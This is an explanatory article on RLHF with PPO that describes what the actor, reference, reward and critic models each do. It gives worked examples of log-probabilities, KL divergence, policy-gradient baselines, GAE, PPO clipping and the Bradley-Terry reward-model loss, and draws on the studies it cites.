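# The actor, reference, reward and critic models in RLHF with PPO, and why each is needed

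## The four models and the terms needed to follow them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on people's judgments of its responses. The model writes a response, a score estimates how much people would like it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The best-known version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, and needs four neural networks at once. The actor is the language model being trained. The reward model scores its finished responses. The critic predicts, partway through a response, how much reward is still to come. The reference model is a frozen copy of the actor from the start of training, used to measure how much the actor has changed since.

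*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO, which uses four large networks, takes more than three times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples). Researchers have therefore had good reason to try leaving out one network or another, and the results are the best evidence of what each is for. The reader needs a few terms to follow that evidence.

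### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used RLHF to train OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens on its list. Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Canberra", some on "Sydney", and very little on each of the other tokens.

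To produce a response, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different responses. RLHF needs this variation because training compares responses and shifts probability from worse ones to better ones.

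The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the response is their product, 0.09. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and 500 tokens at 0.5 each give a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵¹, far smaller than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Papers and code therefore use the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. The three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the token is more likely.

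The same calculation works on text that the model did not write. One pass of a finished response through a language model gives the log-probability of every token in it. During RLHF training with PPO, the reference model only computes these log-probabilities for the actor's responses.

### A response as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning took its vocabulary from settings such as games and robot control. An agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each available action. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's set of next-token probabilities. This is why many papers call the actor "the policy". Text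 generation is unusually predictable between actions, because the new state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

The reward fits this token-by-token description less well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, the reward model gave each summary a single score and did not score individual tokens, because it had learned from labelers' comparisons of whole summaries. The complete response can also be treated as a single action with a single reward, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a bandit problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes its setup this way. That is a fair description of what the reward model does, but the actor and the critic still work token by token.

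The return is the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end of the response. Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight, but Stiennon and colleagues, like most who use RLHF, weighted them all equally. If a response scores 1.3 at the end and there are no other rewards, the return is 1.3 from every token. This is true even if a 300-token response has one bad sentence, so the return doesn't show which sentence was bad. The critic is used to get a more local signal from this single score.

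### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues described what became the standard procedure while building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labelers wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, which until then could only continue internet text, to imitate them. The second stage trains the reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate network learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. The third stage is PPO. The fine-tuned model, now the actor, wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the actor toward higher scores. People supply no labels in this last stage, though a team can collect rankings of the new actor's responses and repeat the second and third stages.

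Training recipes have since become more complex. Nathan Lambert's *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, often including reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In that method, a check, such as whether an answer is correct or a test passes, replaces the learned score. Lambert still treats the three-stage recipe as the foundation of the later ones.

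### What each model reads and outputs

PPO uses four models, which is more than the minimum for this stage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same book, gives that minimum as two, a policy and a reward model. A frozen copy of the policy is the third, and PPO adds the critic as the fourth. The table shows the arrangement that Santacroce and colleagues call the most common and simplest.

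| Model | What it reads | What it outputs | Starting weights | During PPO | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The prompt and the response so far | A probability for each possible next token | The SFT model | Trained | What should come next? |
| Reference model | The prompt and the response the actor wrote | A log-probability for each token of that response | The SFT model | Frozen | How likely was this text before PPO began? |
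| Reward model | The prompt and the complete response | One number | The SFT model with a new output layer, then trained on human preferences | Frozen | How good would people judge this response to be? |
| Critic | The prompt and the response so far | One number at each token | The reward model | Trained | How much reward is still to come from here? |

The starting weights vary somewhat in practice. For example, the final InstructGPT reward model began from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say this was mostly for historical reasons, and that they got similar results when they started from the SFT model.

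The reference model is as large as the actor because it is a copy of it, but the reward model and critic can be much smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a critic with 6 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a network), even when the actor had 175 billion. The four models also don't have to be four complete networks. Santacroce and colleagues built all four from one shared network and two small sets of add-on weights, one for the actor and one for the critic. With the add-ons switched off, the shared network serves as the reference model and the reward model.

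Trained models need much more computing resources than frozen ones. A frozen model only runs forward over the text, while a trained one also needs memory for its gradients (the direction and size of each adjustment) and for the running averages that the training software keeps. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that the actor and the critic therefore take up most of the memory.

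The critic is also called the "value model", "value function" or "value network". A more serious source of confusion is the old policy, which is the snapshot of the actor that wrote the current batch of responses. PPO limits the size of each update relative to this snapshot. The old policy changes with every batch, while the reference model stays fixed throughout. Xiao and Zhu use one symbol for both, which makes it easy to mistake two separate limits on the actor for one. The old policy does not require a fifth network, because PPO needs only its log-probabilities for the tokens in the batch, and software can record those when the actor writes the tokens.

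### Why the critic is not a second reward model

The critic and the reward model look redundant because they are built in almost the same way. Each is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number instead of a probability for each possible next token. They are often the same size, and the critic usually starts as an exact copy of the reward model. The visible difference is minor. The reward model outputs its number only at the last token, while the critic outputs one at every token.

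The reward model scores a finished response, whereas the critic predicts the average score the current actor will get when it completes an unfinished one. Suppose the actor has written "The capital of Australia is" and has one token left to generate. The reward model gives 2 to the response ending in "Canberra" and −1 to the one ending in "Sydney", and the actor picks "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. A perfect critic would output 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8 for the unfinished sentence. If training improves the actor until it picks "Canberra" 90% of the time, the correct output for the same unfinished sentence becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, while the reward model's scores for the two finished sentences stay the same.

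The critic's number is a forecast about this particular actor and goes out of date as the actor changes, so PPO has to keep training the critic. The reward model stands in for a judgment of quality that should not depend on who wrote the text, and Besta and colleagues note that freezing it gives the actor a fixed target. In the example, "Canberra" at first turned out 1.2 better than the critic's forecast. That gap is the advantage, which PPO uses to decide which tokens to make more likely.

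### KL divergence

The last term is the measure of how far the actor has moved from the reference model. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same options, the appendix of RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all options x. In RLHF, P is the actor and Q is the reference model. For each token, take the actor's log-probability minus the reference's; then average these differences, weighting each token by how often the actor would choose it.

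Take a vocabulary of only two tokens. The actor gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives them 0.5 each.

- First token: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.8 × 0.470 = 0.376
- Second token: 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.2 × (−0.916) = −0.183

The sum is about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero, and an actor that always chose the first token would have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from this reference. A single token can contribute a negative amount, as the second one does here, but the total is never negative. Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.22 nats.

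The log-ratios of the tokens add up over a response, so a hundred choices like this one would put the actor about 19 nats from the reference. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so PPO uses the responses the actor wrote. For each token, it takes the actor's log-probability minus the reference's, and over many samples these differences average out to the KL divergence. The KL penalty is a multiple of this difference that RLHF subtracts from the reward.

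Researchers introduced the four models in stages, each to solve a particular problem. The actor and the critic come from reinforcement learning research unrelated to chatbots, where the critic made learning from noisy rewards steadier. The reward model was added because people cannot judge everything an actor writes during training. For one task, continuing a story in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons, while the actor wrote two million continuations. A score learned from so few judgments is trustworthy only on text fairly close to what people judged, and training the actor to raise its score can move its writing far from that text. Researchers added the reference model to limit this drift.

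## Actor and critic before language models, 1992 to 2017

### The policy gradient

The rule that trains the actor is decades older than RLHF. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) described REINFORCE, a class of algorithms for neural networks that sample their outputs from learned probabilities. The network takes an action and receives a reward, and the algorithm raises the log-probability of that action in proportion to the reward. It uses only the reward's value, so it works without information about which action would have been best or how the reward was produced.

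The rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose an actor picks action a with probability π(a), and that action pays R(a). The average reward is

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

with the sum running over all actions. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which to change the actor's weights to raise J fastest. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

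In this form the sum is useless in practice, because it would require trying every action. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), so π(a) ∇ log π(a) can stand in for ∇π(a):

∇J = Σ π(a) × R(a) ∇ log π(a)

This is now an average over actions, weighted by how often the actor takes each one, so sampling can estimate it. Each time the actor picks an action and the reward is observed, R(a) ∇ log π(a) gives one estimate of the gradient. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true gradient, which is called the policy gradient.

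Log-probabilities add up over a series of actions, so the formula becomes a sum as well:

∇J = E[ Σ G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here E means the average over many episodes (complete runs of a task), s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action taken at that step, and G_t is the return from that step on. The formula omits rewards from before step t because the action could not have affected them. It also omits the behavior of the environment because, in Lambert's derivation, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next do not depend on the actor's weights, so their gradient is zero. The actor can therefore learn a game without any model of its rules.

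Williams also covered the case where a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as it does when a language model's response gets one score. The algorithm still works in this case, but Williams reported that it was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the network did.

### Noise, and what a baseline does about it

The slowness has a second cause, which shows up even when the actor takes only one action. Suppose the actor chooses between two equally likely actions, A and B, and a single adjustable number, called a logit, sets the odds between them. Raising the logit makes A more likely. A gives a reward of 11 and B gives a reward of 10, so the logit should go up.

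When A and B are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying this gradient by the reward gives the two possible estimates in the fourth column.

| Action drawn | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 10.5 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 10 | −0.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |
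| Mean | | | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The mean of the two estimates, 0.25, is the true gradient, but neither estimate is close to it. Half the draws move the actor in the wrong direction, because drawing B earns a positive reward and so makes B more likely. The standard deviation of the estimates is 5.25, so even an average over 441 draws would have a typical error as large as the gradient itself. Adding 100 to both rewards would leave the task and the true gradient unchanged, but would change the two estimates to +55.5 and −55.

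As the last column shows, subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward before multiplying fixes the problem by making both estimates exactly 0.25. A's reward is 0.5 more than expected and B's is 0.5 less, so drawing either one raises the logit.

A baseline never changes the mean, as long as it does not depend on which action the actor drew. The amount that a baseline b subtracts from the average estimate is

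Σ π(a) × b ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the same identity as before and moves b outside the sum, which is allowed only because b is the same for every action. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. If b instead equaled the reward of the action drawn, every estimate would be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

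Williams included the baseline in REINFORCE from the start. The change to each weight is a step size, times the reward minus the baseline, times the gradient of the log-probability. Williams also described how, without a baseline, an actor like the one above drifts at random if every reward is positive, with only a slight tendency toward the better action, and can settle permanently on the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update moves the actor toward the better action.

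The proof covers every baseline, so the theory does not settle which one to use. An obvious choice is the average reward, which REINFORCE users tracked as a running average of past rewards. It is usually good but not always the least noisy. If the actor above picks A 90% of the time, its average reward is 10.9, but the baseline that removes all the noise is 10.1. Williams discusses Peter Dayan's work on baselines that minimize variance. These are harder to estimate, and Williams describes their gain over the average reward in Dayan's simulations as slight.

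Longer episodes make the problem worse. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that, when an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the estimate without a baseline has an upper limit proportional to the number of actions. The actual variance may be lower, but the limit fits the intuition that each action in a 500-action episode gets credit for a result that depended mostly on the other 499.

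### The value function

One number is a poor baseline when some states are much better than others. A chess player who is a queen ahead should expect to win, and a win from there says little about the last move. The proof above needs the baseline to be the same for every action, but it can differ from state to state. The natural choice is the average return from the current state, and a function that gives this average for every state is the value function. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set out the standard definitions, which for an episode that ends look like this:

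- V(s) = the average return when the actor starts in state s
- Q(s, a) = the average return when the actor starts in state s, takes action a first, and then carries on as usual

The two are linked, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the actor's probabilities. The advantage is their difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive for actions that do better than the actor's average from that state and negative for actions that do worse. In the example, V is 10.5, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

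Nobody knows V exactly in any sizeable task, so a second learner, the critic, has to estimate it. Actor-critic algorithms predate REINFORCE, and Williams cites some from 1983. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues later wrote in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had therefore received little attention. They added that fast learning seemed to depend on having a learned value function to make the gradient estimates less noisy.

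Besides accounting for differences between states, a critic improves on a batch average because its weights retain what it learned from past episodes. Most of this remains useful as long as the actor changes slowly. By contrast, Konda and Tsitsiklis point out in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* that an actor-only method estimates each new gradient independently of all earlier estimates.

### Temporal-difference errors and GAE

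The simplest way to estimate an action's advantage with a critic is to subtract the critic's prediction from the return that followed the action, G_t − V(s_t). This removes the noise that comes from starting in a good or bad state, but not the noise from what happens after the action, so a brilliant move followed by a blunder can get a negative estimate.

The critic can help with this too, because it also has a prediction for the state the action led to. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the two predictions:

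δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward received immediately after the action, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. The numbers below use γ = 1, which weights all rewards equally. A positive TD error means that the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate of future rewards after the action is higher than its estimate just before the action.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined both ideas in one formula, which became standard. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from the action onward, with weights that shrink at a rate set by λ, a number between 0 and 1:

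Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The hat on Â marks an estimate. GAE can also be described as a weighted average of all the estimates that use one, two, three or more steps of observed rewards before switching to the critic's prediction. λ sets how much weight the longer estimates get.

In a three-move game where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the actor's chance of winning. In one such game, the critic predicts 0.5 before the first move, 0.8 before the second and 0.2 before the third, and the actor then wins.

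| Move | Prediction before the move | TD error, which is also the advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The choice of λ matters for the second move, after which the critic's estimate of the chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2. With λ = 0, the move gets an advantage of −0.6 and becomes less likely, but with λ = 1 it gets +0.2 and becomes more likely, because the actor still won the game.

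If the critic is right, the λ = 1 estimate is wrong here, but more games would correct it, since the actor will lose four times out of five from that position. At λ = 1 the TD errors add up to the return minus V(s_t), because every later prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. The only prediction left is V(s_t), which is a baseline, so by the proof above the estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is, though it is noisy.

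If the critic wrongly rates the position after the second move as weak, λ = 0 penalizes a good move in every game that passes through that position, until the critic changes its prediction. Unlike a baseline, the prediction for the next state depends on the action taken, so its errors do not average out. Low values of λ therefore give less noise but pass the critic's errors on to the actor.

Schulman and colleagues considered this kind of bias more serious than noise, because more samples reduce noise, but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor result even with unlimited data. In their experiments, values of λ fairly close to 1 worked best. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best values were between 0.92 and 0.99, based on results averaged over 21 runs. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, they were between 0.96 and 0.99. Setting λ to 0 led to what the paper calls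 excessive bias and poor performance.

The same experiments included runs without a critic, which used the average return at each time step across the batch as the baseline. A critic with λ = 0.96 gave the best results for a four-legged robot learning to walk. For a two-legged robot learning to stand up, a critic always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. In that task the critic helped mostly as a baseline, and replacing later rewards with its predictions added little.

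### Training the critic

The critic learns by ordinary regression. After each batch, training adjusts its weights φ to reduce the squared error

L(φ) = average over all steps of ( V_φ(s_t) − G_t )²

where G_t is the return the actor actually obtained from that state. A squared error is suitable because the number that minimizes it is the mean. If the same state led once to a return of 11 and once to 10, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is 10.5, which is the baseline that worked in the two-action example. In large tasks the actor almost never visits the same state twice. The critic then has to generalize from similar states, as any neural network does.

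The target can also be the GAE estimate plus the critic's earlier prediction, instead of the observed return. Wei and colleagues give this as the general form. The target stays fixed while the critic trains on it. Schulman and colleagues tried such blended targets and noticed no difference in performance. They also limited how much the critic could change on each batch, to keep it from fitting the latest returns too closely.

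The order of the two updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues computed the advantages for each batch before training the critic on it. If the critic trained first and fit the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero, so every advantage would also be zero and the actor would learn nothing from the batch.

At low λ, an outdated critic can hinder the actor's learning. If the actor in the three-move game learned to win from the position valued at 0.2, a frozen critic would still score moves that lead there as blunders, and the actor would learn to avoid them. Ideally, the critic learns faster than the actor changes. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that their actor-critic algorithms converge provided the actor's step size becomes negligible relative to the critic's, so that the actor is nearly constant while the critic learns. Their proof covers critics that are linear in a set of features,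 so it is only a guide for neural networks.

### PPO and the old policy

The policy gradient is also inefficient because its formula averages over actions that the current actor takes. Each update changes the actor, so strictly, a batch can be used for only one update. Collecting a batch is often the most resource-intensive part of training, so researchers wanted to use each one several times. However, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeating the update on the same batch often causes destructively large changes to the actor.

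The first part of the solution is a correction for the mismatch. For each action in the batch, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current actor to its probability under the old policy, the snapshot that collected the batch:

ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

If the old policy took an action 10% of the time and the current actor would take it 12% of the time, the ratio ρ_t is 1.2. Multiplying the action's advantage by 1.2 corrects for the action appearing less often in the batch than it would under the current actor. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Before the first update, all the ratios are 1 and the gradient of ρ_t Â_t equals the policy gradient.

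The correction becomes unreliable as the two policies move apart. It adjusts for how often the actor would take each action, but not for the new states those actions would lead to, and the ratio for a single action that happened to turn out well can grow without limit. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limited these problems by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. The GAE experiments used TRPO to train their actors. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes TRPO as highly inefficient and hard to apply to large tasks, because it must solve a constrained optimization problem at every update. TRPO also did not work with networks in which the actor and critic share weights.

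PPO replaces the constraint with a change to the objective:

L = E[ min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is within the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit. The range is 0.8 to 1.2 when ε = 0.2, the value that did best in the paper's tests. The table shows the direction in which each action's own term pushes its probability.

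| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Up | Up | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Down | Down |

For an action with an advantage of +1, the objective rises as the probability ratio goes from 1 to 1.2. Beyond 1.2, the clipped term stays at 1.2 and the minimum selects it, so making the action more likely no longer increases the objective. For an action with an advantage of −1, making the action less likely stops increasing the objective once the ratio falls to 0.8.

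The minimum handles the two remaining corners of the table. Because all actions share the same weights, an update that makes one action more likely can change the probability of another in the wrong direction. Suppose a bad action, with an advantage of −1, has drifted up to a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum selects −1.5, which still has a gradient, so training can make the action less likely again. Clipping alone would remove that gradient and leave the error in place. The shared weights also mean that PPO removes the benefit of leaving the clipping range but does not strictly keep the ratios within it.

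This is what makes several updates per batch safe enough in practice. Each action pushes the actor until its ratio reaches the limit, and then its push stops. A round of PPO goes as follows:

1. The actor, which for this round is also the old policy, collects a batch.
2. The critic's predictions and the rewards give an advantage for every action.
3. The actor and the critic train on the batch for several passes, in small portions.
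4. The updated actor becomes the old policy for the next round.

For the simulated robots in the paper, each batch had 2,048 steps. Training went through the batch ten times in minibatches of 64 steps, making 320 updates where the plain policy gradient would have made one. For Atari games, training made 12 updates on each batch of 1,024 steps. Both setups used GAE with λ = 0.95.

PPO keeps the policy change small in each round but does not limit the total change over many rounds. An action whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten rounds ends up about six times as likely as it was at the start. RLHF uses a fixed reference model to limit the total change.

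Schulman and colleagues first compared clipping with its alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that random behavior got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than random behavior, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. They also tried penalizing KL divergence from the old policy. The best average was 0.72 with a fixed coefficient and 0.74 with one that doubled or halved to keep the divergence near a target. All of these limits did far better than no limit, and the differences among them were much smaller.

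PPO did better than earlier algorithms, including TRPO and A2C (an actor-critic method without clipping), on almost all of the robotics tasks. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, on 30 games. ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that reuses old data, did best on 18, and A2C on one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER did best on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO therefore had the advantages of learning quickly and being much simpler than ACER, but it did not always produce the best final actor.

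In all of these experiments, the simulator or game supplied the reward, either calculated with a formula from the robot's movement or given as points scored. The actor could collect as many rewards as computing time allowed.

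## The reward model: learning a score from pairwise preferences, 2017 to 2026

Unlike a simulator, people cannot supply as many rewards as an actor needs. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize, the actor wrote two million summaries, but the researchers had at most 60,000 human judgments. Each judgment covered four summaries, so people could have read at most 240,000, about an eighth of the total, and the reward model had to score the rest.

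### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method comes from work on games and simulated robots. Researchers had already trained agents on human ratings, mostly for much simpler tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the approach affordable for large neural networks. Their actors never saw the true reward, and three processes ran side by side:

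- The actor practiced the task and learned from rewards that a second network predicted.
- Software took pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from this practice and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
- The reward network trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips. With 700 comparisons, actors did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as actors that learned from the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert the actor never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it did better than an actor that learned from the game's own score. An untrained actor rarely passes another car, but the contractors also rewarded progress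 toward passing one.

The method also worked for tasks that had no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips repeatedly and land upright, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour. For the Atari games, they estimated that computing for one run cost about $25 and five hours of labeling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. People judged less than 1% of the actors' behavior.

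### Why people compare and do not grade

In an early version of their system, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but these ratings were hard to use. Good labelers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert their ratings to a common scale. Many ratings clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy. Labelers also adjusted their standards as the actor's writing changed, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same thing as a 7 at the start.

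Pairwise comparisons avoid most of the inconsistency in how labelers use a rating scale. If a strict labeler would score two summaries 4 and 6, and a generous one would score them 7 and 9, both prefer the second.

Comparisons can be useful even when the labeler is consistent. Christiano and colleagues also tested a simulated labeler that knew the true reward and made no mistakes. On the robotics tasks, learning from its comparisons worked much better than learning from exact reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

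Comparisons are still noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, two of the researchers made the same choice about 60% of the time. Two hired labelers agreed 38% of the time when judging how positive a story continuation was and 46% of the time when judging summaries of Reddit posts. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

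P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A network's output can be negative, so the reward model outputs the logarithm of the strength, r, and s = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other.

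Training looks for the weights that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. As with the probabilities of tokens, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply probabilities. With a minus sign, so that lower is better, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability that a labeler prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The table covers each choice the labeler could make, and its last two columns show how strongly training pushes each score up or down.

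| Labeler's choice | Probability the model gave that choice | Loss | Push on A's score | Push on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 |

Training always raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The gradient on each score has magnitude 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so less probable choices have a larger effect.

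Suppose many people judge the same pair, 69% choose A, and A's score is 0.8 higher than B's. Each vote for A pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.31, and each vote for B pushes them together with a strength of 0.69. The total pushes are equal (0.69 × 0.31 and 0.31 × 0.69), so the gap stays at 0.8. In principle, the gap reflects how lopsided the vote is. An even split corresponds to a gap of 0, and a gap of 2 means that 88% prefer the higher-scoring response.

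A pair with a single label has no such balance point, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a huge gap never implied certainty. For language models, the usual precaution has been to go through the data only once, which may be too cautious. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2*, and eight of their best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

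The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so training does not fix a zero point. Because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, training also does not determine how scores on different prompts relate.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the true policy gradient unchanged, as the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 11 showed. But the critic still has to learn this arbitrary offset, and the effect of any fixed reward that the researchers add depends on it. For example, Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to summaries that did not end properly, which is a penalty only if ordinary summaries score higher.

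Researchers therefore shift the scores before PPO begins. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' example responses. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1 on the starting model's text, which kept the size of the rewards consistent each time they retrained the reward model.

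### Building and training the reward model

Scoring a response requires understanding its text, so researchers build the reward model from a trained language model and replace its last layer. The new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers that the rest of the network produces at the end of the response. Its weights start out random, and training on comparisons adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

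Reading the prompt takes much of a labeler's time, so collecting several judgments per prompt is efficient, as in InstructGPT's rankings. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate training examples, and the reward model overfit: it learned the particular responses in the data instead of what made them good. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could train the model on the same response eight times. The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element and average their losses:

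loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

The model scores each response once, reuses that score in every pair that includes the response, and is updated once for the whole ranking. This took much less computation, and accuracy on new comparisons improved greatly.

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, eight times as many comparisons would add only about 3 points.

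Very small reward models can do no better than guessing. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained one with 1.4 billion parameters on about 10,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. It was right on 48.0% of comparisons about harmlessness and 44.6% of those about helpfulness.

### Accuracy and biases

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can predict the preferences of labelers whose data it wasn't trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the held-out group. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

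The reward model therefore predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. A model can do better than that by learning the majority view, because a single labeler often departs from it. If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

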